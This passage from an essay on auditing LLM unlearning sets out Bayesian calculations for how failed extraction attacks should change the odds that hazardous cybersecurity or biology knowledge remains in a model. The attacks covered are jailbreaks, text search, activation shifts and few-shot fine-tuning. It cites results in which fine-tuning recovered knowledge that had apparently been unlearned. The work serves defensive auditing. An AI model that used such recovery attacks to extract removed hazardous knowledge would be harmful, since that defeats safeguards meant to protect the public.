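*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports conflicting results from two kinds of test. The researchers converted the internal state at each layer into words to see whether an unlearned model was computing the answers to questions about cybersecurity. In models from one of their two unlearning techniques, they found no sign of the answers at any layer. But fine-tuning on a few examples from the forget set, or closely related to it, fully recovered the knowledge, while fine-tuning on unrelated examples did not.

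A few examples from the forget set can reteach some of what they contain, but they are unlikely to teach a whole subject. The researchers also found that attacks aimed at biology could recover knowledge of cybersecurity, which is hard to explain by reteaching. More likely, the readout missed the knowledge because the unlearned models no longer computed the answers.

The joint formula can handle such a conflict in either direction. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of Dingeto's probe, that a probe has power 0.95 against an output block and 0.05 against disrupted computation. Suppose also that fine-tuning has power 0.9 against both, and let f be 0.05 for each test. The mechanism that the unlearning method is more likely to produce gets a weight of 0.9.

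| Result | Disrupted computation more likely | Output block more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds nothing, fine-tuning succeeds | 147 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Probe finds the knowledge, fine-tuning fails | 2.7 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

If the method probably disrupts the computation and fine-tuning recovers the knowledge, a failed probe hardly lowers the odds from the 162 to 1 that fine-tuning alone would give. If instead the probe finds the knowledge on such a model and fine-tuning fails, the odds that the knowledge is present fall below the initial 9 to 1. The probe would seldom find the knowledge there even if the model had it, so it succeeds almost as often when the knowledge is gone. On a model that probably blocks its output, the same two results raise the odds.

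Before relying on a failed fine-tuning attack in such a conflict, the tester should rerun it at other learning rates.

### The order of results, and evidence from outside the attacks

The final odds don't depend on the order of the results. If the text search fails first, it multiplies the odds by 0.40, and the jailbreaks' failure then multiplies them by 0.70. If the jailbreaks fail first, their factor is 0.43 and the text search's is 0.65. Both products are 0.28. Each attack's failure lowers the odds more when it comes first, so it makes little sense to ask how much each failure contributed on its own.

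The order of the attacks can matter if one of them changes the model. For example, a jailbreak may work on a fine-tuned copy but fail on the original. Each attack should therefore start from a fresh copy of the original model, unless the tester means to treat the sequence as a single attack.

Stone and colleagues updated their map of the Atlantic in the same way. They represented the possible positions of the wreck with 75,000 weighted points. After each of four failed searches, they multiplied each point's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. The final map guided the 2011 search, which found the wreck after a week.

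They also had evidence that did not come from searching the sea floor, such as the places where bodies had drifted. They used the drift to estimate the location of the wreck, then averaged this estimate with two others, giving it a weight of 30%. In retrospect, they thought they should have treated the drift as a likelihood and multiplied by it. The difference matters for unlearned models too. Suppose the record of earlier methods gives a 90% probability that the knowledge is present, and independent evidence is four times as likely if the knowledge is present as if it is absent. From even odds, that evidence alone would give 80%. Averaging 90% and 80% gives 85%, so a second reason to believe that the knowledge is present would make the assessor less confident of it. Multiplying gives odds of 36 to 1, or 97%.

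Knowing how the unlearning method works is often the most useful evidence of this kind. In their version of RMU, Che and colleagues changed only layers 5, 6 and 7 of a 32-layer model. The other 29 layers still hold any information they held before, regardless of the attack results, though those layers may not be enough to reconstruct the answers. For ELM and RR, they trained a small correction to add to the existing weights, which also leaves much of the original model in place.

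Such details affect the weights of the mechanisms as well as the prior. Suppose the developer used a method like RMU, so the assessor gives disrupted computation a weight of 0.8 and the other two mechanisms 0.1 each. With the same prior odds of 9 to 1, the probability after the text search and the jailbreaks fail is now 83% instead of 72%.

The assessor must still avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the prior comes from the record of RMU models, the fact that RMU changes only a few layers shouldn't raise it further, because that fact partly explains the record. The same applies to measurements of a model's internal states. Goel and colleagues found that their residual-knowledge score correlates with how vulnerable a model is to known attacks, so if such an attack has already succeeded, a high score adds less evidence than it would alone.

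## A complete calculation, and how much depends on the assessor's choices

Suppose the assessor in the running example commissions three attacks, and all of them fail: the automatic search for a piece of text, the hand-written jailbreaks and the activation shift. The prior odds are 9 to 1, based on the record of earlier unlearning methods. The weights for the hiding mechanisms are the same as before: 0.6 for an output block, 0.3 for disrupted computation and 0.1 for facts hidden separately, which none of the attacks can reach.

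| Stage | Likelihood ratio | Odds of presence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Text search fails | 0.40 | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| Jailbreaks fail | 0.70 | 2.5 to 1 | 72% |
| Activation shift fails | 0.46 | 1.15 to 1 | 53% |

Each ratio is conditional on the earlier failures, and their product is 0.128, the probability that all three attacks would miss knowledge the model holds. After three failures, the model is still slightly more likely than not to hold the knowledge. The table uses f = 0.

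### Which inputs matter most

An assessor might start at 97% for a close relative of RMU, and an optimist might start at 50% for a new method with good published results. The next table shows where each would end after the same three failures, and how changing one other assumption would affect the result.

| Assumption | Joint miss probability | From 50% | From 90% | From 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
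| As above | 0.128 | 11% | 53% | 80% |
| Disrupted computation at 0.8, output block at 0.1 | 0.147 | 13% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% chance that faulty scoring hides any recovery | 0.215 | 18% | 66% | 87% |
| Attacks never miss the two reachable mechanisms | 0.100 | 9% | 47% | 76% |
| Separate hiding at 0.3 | 0.321 | 24% | 74% | 91% |
| Separate hiding at 0.01 | 0.040 | 4% | 27% | 57% |

The prior makes a large difference to the result. The split of weight between the two reachable mechanisms matters little, because these three attacks cover both fairly well, but the weight on separate hiding matters far more. Cutting that weight from 0.1 to 0.01, with the other two at 0.66 and 0.33, lowers the final estimate of the assessor who began at 90% to 27%. If the weight stayed at 0.1, perfecting all the attacks against the other two mechanisms would lower the estimate only to 47%.

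The assessor needs a reason for giving separate hiding a starting weight as low as 0.01, and the failed attacks don't provide one. They make separate hiding a larger share of the remaining probability that the knowledge is present. With a starting weight of 0.1, that share is 78% after all three attacks have failed. A good reason would have to come from the details of the unlearning method, or from an attack that has been shown to find separately hidden facts in models built to contain them.

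### Working backwards from the answer

An assessor can also start from the probability that a decision requires and calculate how strong the evidence would have to be. The required likelihood ratio is the target odds divided by the prior odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so if the prior odds are 9 to 1, the combined likelihood ratio must be 1 to 171.

| Target probability of presence | From 50% | From 90% | From 97% |
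|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none needed | 1 to 9 | 1 to 32 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 81 | 1 to 291 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 1 to 171 | 1 to 614 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 891 | 1 to 3,201 |

The three attacks gave a ratio of about 1 to 8. Because 10% of the weight is out of their reach, more attacks of the same kinds can't take the ratio past 1 to 10, so they can't reach 1 to 171.

Reducing the unreachable weight wouldn't be enough by itself either. If that weight were 0.001, the knowledge would still have a 22% probability of being present after the three failures. To reach 5%, the attacks would also have to miss the other two mechanisms about one-sixth as often as they do now.

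The assessor should do this calculation before anyone runs an attack. If the target couldn't be reached even if every attack failed, the money is better spent on a new kind of attack.

### The worst case the assessor cannot rule out

Few assessors could defend a weight of exactly 0.6 for an output block. Engineers who assess safety-critical software also seldom have grounds for a complete prior. For example, they may have to judge whether a nuclear reactor's protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, based on tests in which it never failed.

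Some assessors use conservative Bayesian inference. They state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and report the worst posterior that any of those priors gives.

For the unlearned model, suppose the assessor can defend prior odds between 4 to 1 and 19 to 1, the range from the record of earlier methods. Suppose they can also defend the attack powers and a weight of at most 0.2 on separate hiding, but have no view on how to divide the remaining weight. The worst prior consistent with these limits starts at 19 to 1, with 0.2 on separate hiding and the rest on disrupted computation, which all three attacks miss with probability 0.056. The joint miss probability is then 0.245, so after the three failures the probability that the knowledge is still present is 82%. The most favourable prior starts at 4 to 1 and puts all the weight on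 an output block, which gives a probability of 7%.

The conservative answer is 82%. A robustness analysis would report both 7% and 82%, and treat the gap as a measure of how little the assessor knows. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) distinguishes this from a conservative analysis, which considers only whether the worst value is acceptable. That seems the right test for a developer deciding whether to release a model with dangerous knowledge, but the 7% is worth publishing too, because it shows how much the answer might change with better evidence.

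### When more good results lower confidence

Most calculations of software reliability assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the effect of slightly doubting this assumption. Their assessors began 60–83% confident that a system failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and gave a 5% probability to positive correlation, meaning that successes tend to follow successes. As the system passed more tests, the worst-case confidence in this claim about its failure rate rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

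The fall occurs because a long enough run of passes suggests that the tests are uninformative. Perhaps they were all easy, or the program that checks the answers is broken. If tests are perfectly correlated, the first result settles all the others, so a system slightly worse than the target has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million. A good but imperfect system should occasionally fail independent tests, so an unbroken run of passes becomes increasingly unlikely as the number of tests grows.

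Their other paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), adds a case closer to unlearning. If the system might have no faults at all, flawless results never become suspicious, so confidence doesn't fall, but it does have a limit. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 5% probability of positive correlation, worst-case confidence can't exceed about 93%, however many tests the system passes. The paper also finds that a few failures can eventually help, because they prove that the tests aren't perfectly correlated.

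A model that has lost the knowledge resembles the faultless system. If f is zero, it will withstand every attack, so more failed attacks can't raise the odds that the knowledge is present. They lower those odds only until the remaining mechanisms are all ones that the attacks can't reach.

But if f is above zero, a model without the knowledge should occasionally appear to have it. Suppose the runs of an attack are independent, each with s = 0.3 and f = 0.05. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the scoring program is broken and records every run as a failure. To keep the example simple, the table leaves out unreachable mechanisms.

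| Failed runs | Presence if the scoring certainly works | Presence with a 1% chance of broken scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 66% | 67% |
| 10 | 30% | 36% |
| 20 | 2% | 21% |
| 50 | about 0% | 51% |
| 100 | about 0% | 85% |

Even a model without the knowledge should have produced about five false recoveries in 100 runs. There were none, so the scoring is probably broken, and the assessor's estimate is nearly back at 90%. A single run on a model known to hold the knowledge would be more informative than the last 80 runs in the table, because a success would show that the scoring can register a recovery.

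In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. In their example, witnesses normally pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are flawed, and in those, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can then establish guilt with 95% certainty. The paper connects this to an ancient Jewish rule that a defendant was acquitted if the judges voted unanimously for death.

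The reliability papers' numbers don't apply to unlearning. Their test cases are random samples of the demands a system will meet in use, while testers choose recovery attacks deliberately, so a count of failed attacks doesn't estimate a failure rate. The papers' warning about small doubts still applies. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passed 100,000 tests. An assessor certain that the test results were independent could claim with 99% confidence that the system failed less than once in about 21,000 demands. If the same assessor allowed a 0.35% probability that the results were positively correlated, they could claim only that it failed less than once in ten demands.

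A more cautious prior also requires more testing. In Salako and Muhammad's main comparison, an assessor wants a 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. With the worst prior that agrees with the uniform one on three broad ranges, the assessor needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

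They also point out that conservatism is "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior depends on the claim. A prior that is cautious about a developer's claim to have removed the knowledge would be reckless for a regulator who wants to show that the developer left it in. So assessors could not agree on one pessimistic prior and use it for every claim.

### Whether to report the ratio without the prior

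Readers of an audit may have different priors, so the assessor can publish the likelihood ratio and let each reader multiply it by their own prior odds. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015), a proposal for reporting statistical tests, does this with an HIV vaccine trial in Thailand. Many scientists thought success was unlikely because the trial combined two vaccines, neither of which had worked alone. Of the 8,197 people vaccinated, 51 caught HIV, compared with 74 of the 8,198 who received a placebo. The paper leaves out the prior odds and reports how much more probable this result is if the vaccine works than if it doesn't.

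But the ratio also required a judgement about how well the vaccine would work if it worked at all. The study designers' assumptions gave a ratio of 4.0. The most favourable assumptions described in the paper as reasonable gave 5.63, and no assumptions could raise the ratio above 8.35. So the ratio was uncertain by a factor of about two, which is small compared with disagreements about the prior.

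The objection is much stronger in an extraction audit. In the sensitivity table, changing the weight on separate hiding from 0.01 to 0.3 changes the ratio by a factor of eight, almost as much as changing the prior from 50% to 90%. Strevens's worry that investigators may not agree on the likelihoods therefore fully applies, and reporting only "0.128" would make the result seem more objective than it is.

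The remedy is to report each attack's measured power against each mechanism separately from the weights and the prior. A reader who disagrees with the weights can then redo the calculation in a minute. Choosing the test models still takes judgement, but critics can check the measured powers.

### Publishing only the failures

All of this assumes that the assessor sees every result. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, give a formula for the evidence that remains when researchers publish only the results they like. For a developer, the welcome results are failed attacks. Suppose it runs n independent attacks and publishes one failure if it gets any. Adapted to this case, the likelihood ratio is:

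(1 − sⁿ) / (1 − fⁿ)

The table uses s at 0.8 and f at 0.05.

| Attacks run | Likelihood ratio of one published failure | Odds of presence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 4.4 to 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 6.1 to 1 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 8.0 to 1 | 89% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 8.9 to 1 | 90% |

With enough attempts, even a good attack will probably fail once on a model that still holds the knowledge, so the published failure is no longer evidence that the knowledge is gone. The reader needs to know how many attacks the developer ran. If the developer ran five and published every failure, a single published failure would mean the other four attacks succeeded, and the odds that the model still holds the knowledge would be over 100,000 to 1.

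Chikina and Pegden also show that publishing weak evidence can backfire. They imagine a museum where villagers display evidence of the animals in a nearby forest. An animal with many blurry photographs and no sharp ones is less likely to exist than an animal with no photographs at all. The blurry photographs show that people looked for the animal, and they would probably have taken a sharp one if it existed.

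A developer that publishes only failed prompting attacks is in a similar position. It has the weights and could easily fine-tune the model, so a report on prompting alone suggests that it may also have tried fine-tuning and not published the result. Suppose the reader puts the chance that it tried fine-tuning at 80%, assumes it would have published a failure, and sets s at 0.9 and f at 0.05. The missing result then has a likelihood ratio of 3.8. The failed prompting, with s at 1/6 and f at zero, has a ratio of 0.83. Together they raise the probability that the knowledge is present from 90% to 97%.

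This depends on the reader's guess about what the developer tried. If the developer states that it did no fine-tuning, the effect disappears.

### Stopping early

Stopping early is much less of a problem than hiding results. A tester may plan ten attacks and give up after four failures, or stop at the first success. If the report includes every attack made, the likelihood ratio is the same as if the tester had planned that number from the start. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* explains that a stopping rule makes some results more likely to appear, but does so equally under both hypotheses, so its effect cancels out of the ratio. The usual significance tests, by contrast, need a correction for the stopping rule.

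However, *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) notes that a stopping rule can itself be informative. If a developer withdraws a tester's access just as a fine-tuning run begins to show progress, the assessor should treat the withdrawal as evidence. A report should therefore record who decided to stop and what they knew at the time.

The choice of prior can also make the final odds inaccurate. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2020) repeated an earlier simulation of 40,000 experiments, each stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Hypotheses that ended at given odds were true about as often as those odds implied. But the simulation drew its true values from the same prior that the analysis used. When researchers choose a prior for convenience, the odds can be less accurate. In *Optional Stopping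 with Bayes Factors*, Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) also conclude that performance in practice depends on the details of the model, the prior and the purpose.

For an audit, the main risk is in measuring s. The uniform prior used earlier to estimate s from test models was chosen for convenience. A tester who keeps adding test models and stops when the success rate looks high may overestimate s, which makes later failures look more informative than they are. Fixing the number of test models in advance avoids this.

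### What a safety case would require

Developers may want to use a failed extraction attempt in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how confident a developer must be in each part of such an argument. They used a small fragment of a published argument about cyberattacks. The claim in this fragment is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days, and it holds only if all seven of the fragment's components hold.

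If the components are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the seven probabilities. For 95% overall, each must be about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Adding up the doubts instead is more cautious but gives almost the same requirement, because seven doubts of 0.7% make about 5%.

Suppose "the hazardous biology knowledge is gone" were one of seven such components. The probability that the knowledge is still present would then have to fall to 0.7%. Starting from odds of 9 to 1 that it is present, this requires a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 1,300, whereas the three failed attacks gave a ratio of 1 to 8.

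Barrett and colleagues warn against reading too much into their figure. The components may not be independent, and splitting an argument into more steps lowers the total, so a more thorough argument can score worse. They also suggest that confidence may improve when several different arguments support the same claim. A developer's case therefore probably shouldn't rest on removal alone. If other safeguards would prevent misuse even with the knowledge still in the weights, the case can hold despite considerable doubt about whether unlearning worked.

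They also recommend involving outsiders whose job is to find flaws, since a team building a safety case is inclined to believe it. In one example, an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. For extraction attempts, outside testers would need the model's weights and enough time to tune their own attacks.

### What to demand in a report

An auditor who receives a report of failed extraction attempts should ask for the following:

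1. What counts as the knowledge being present, including how much of it, and the score that would have counted as a recovery. The tester should have fixed both before the first attack.
2. How the developer did the unlearning, and whether it trained the model against any of the attacks.
3. Every attack anyone ran on the model, with all settings and random seeds, including the attacks that succeeded or broke down.
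4. Who decided to stop testing, and why.
5. The results of the same attacks, scored by the same program, on models known to hold the knowledge and on a model that never had it.
6. Answers to individual questions as well as average scores.
7. Each attack's measured power against each hiding mechanism, listed separately from the weights and the prior.
8. The weight on mechanisms that none of the attacks could reach, with the reason for it.
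9. The final probability under the least favourable assumptions that the evidence allows.
10. What outside testers found, and what access they had.

Few developers could supply all of this today. If the fifth item is missing, nobody has measured s or f for these attacks, and the auditor should stay close to the prior. If the eighth is missing, the auditor has to choose a weight, and the answer depends heavily on that choice.
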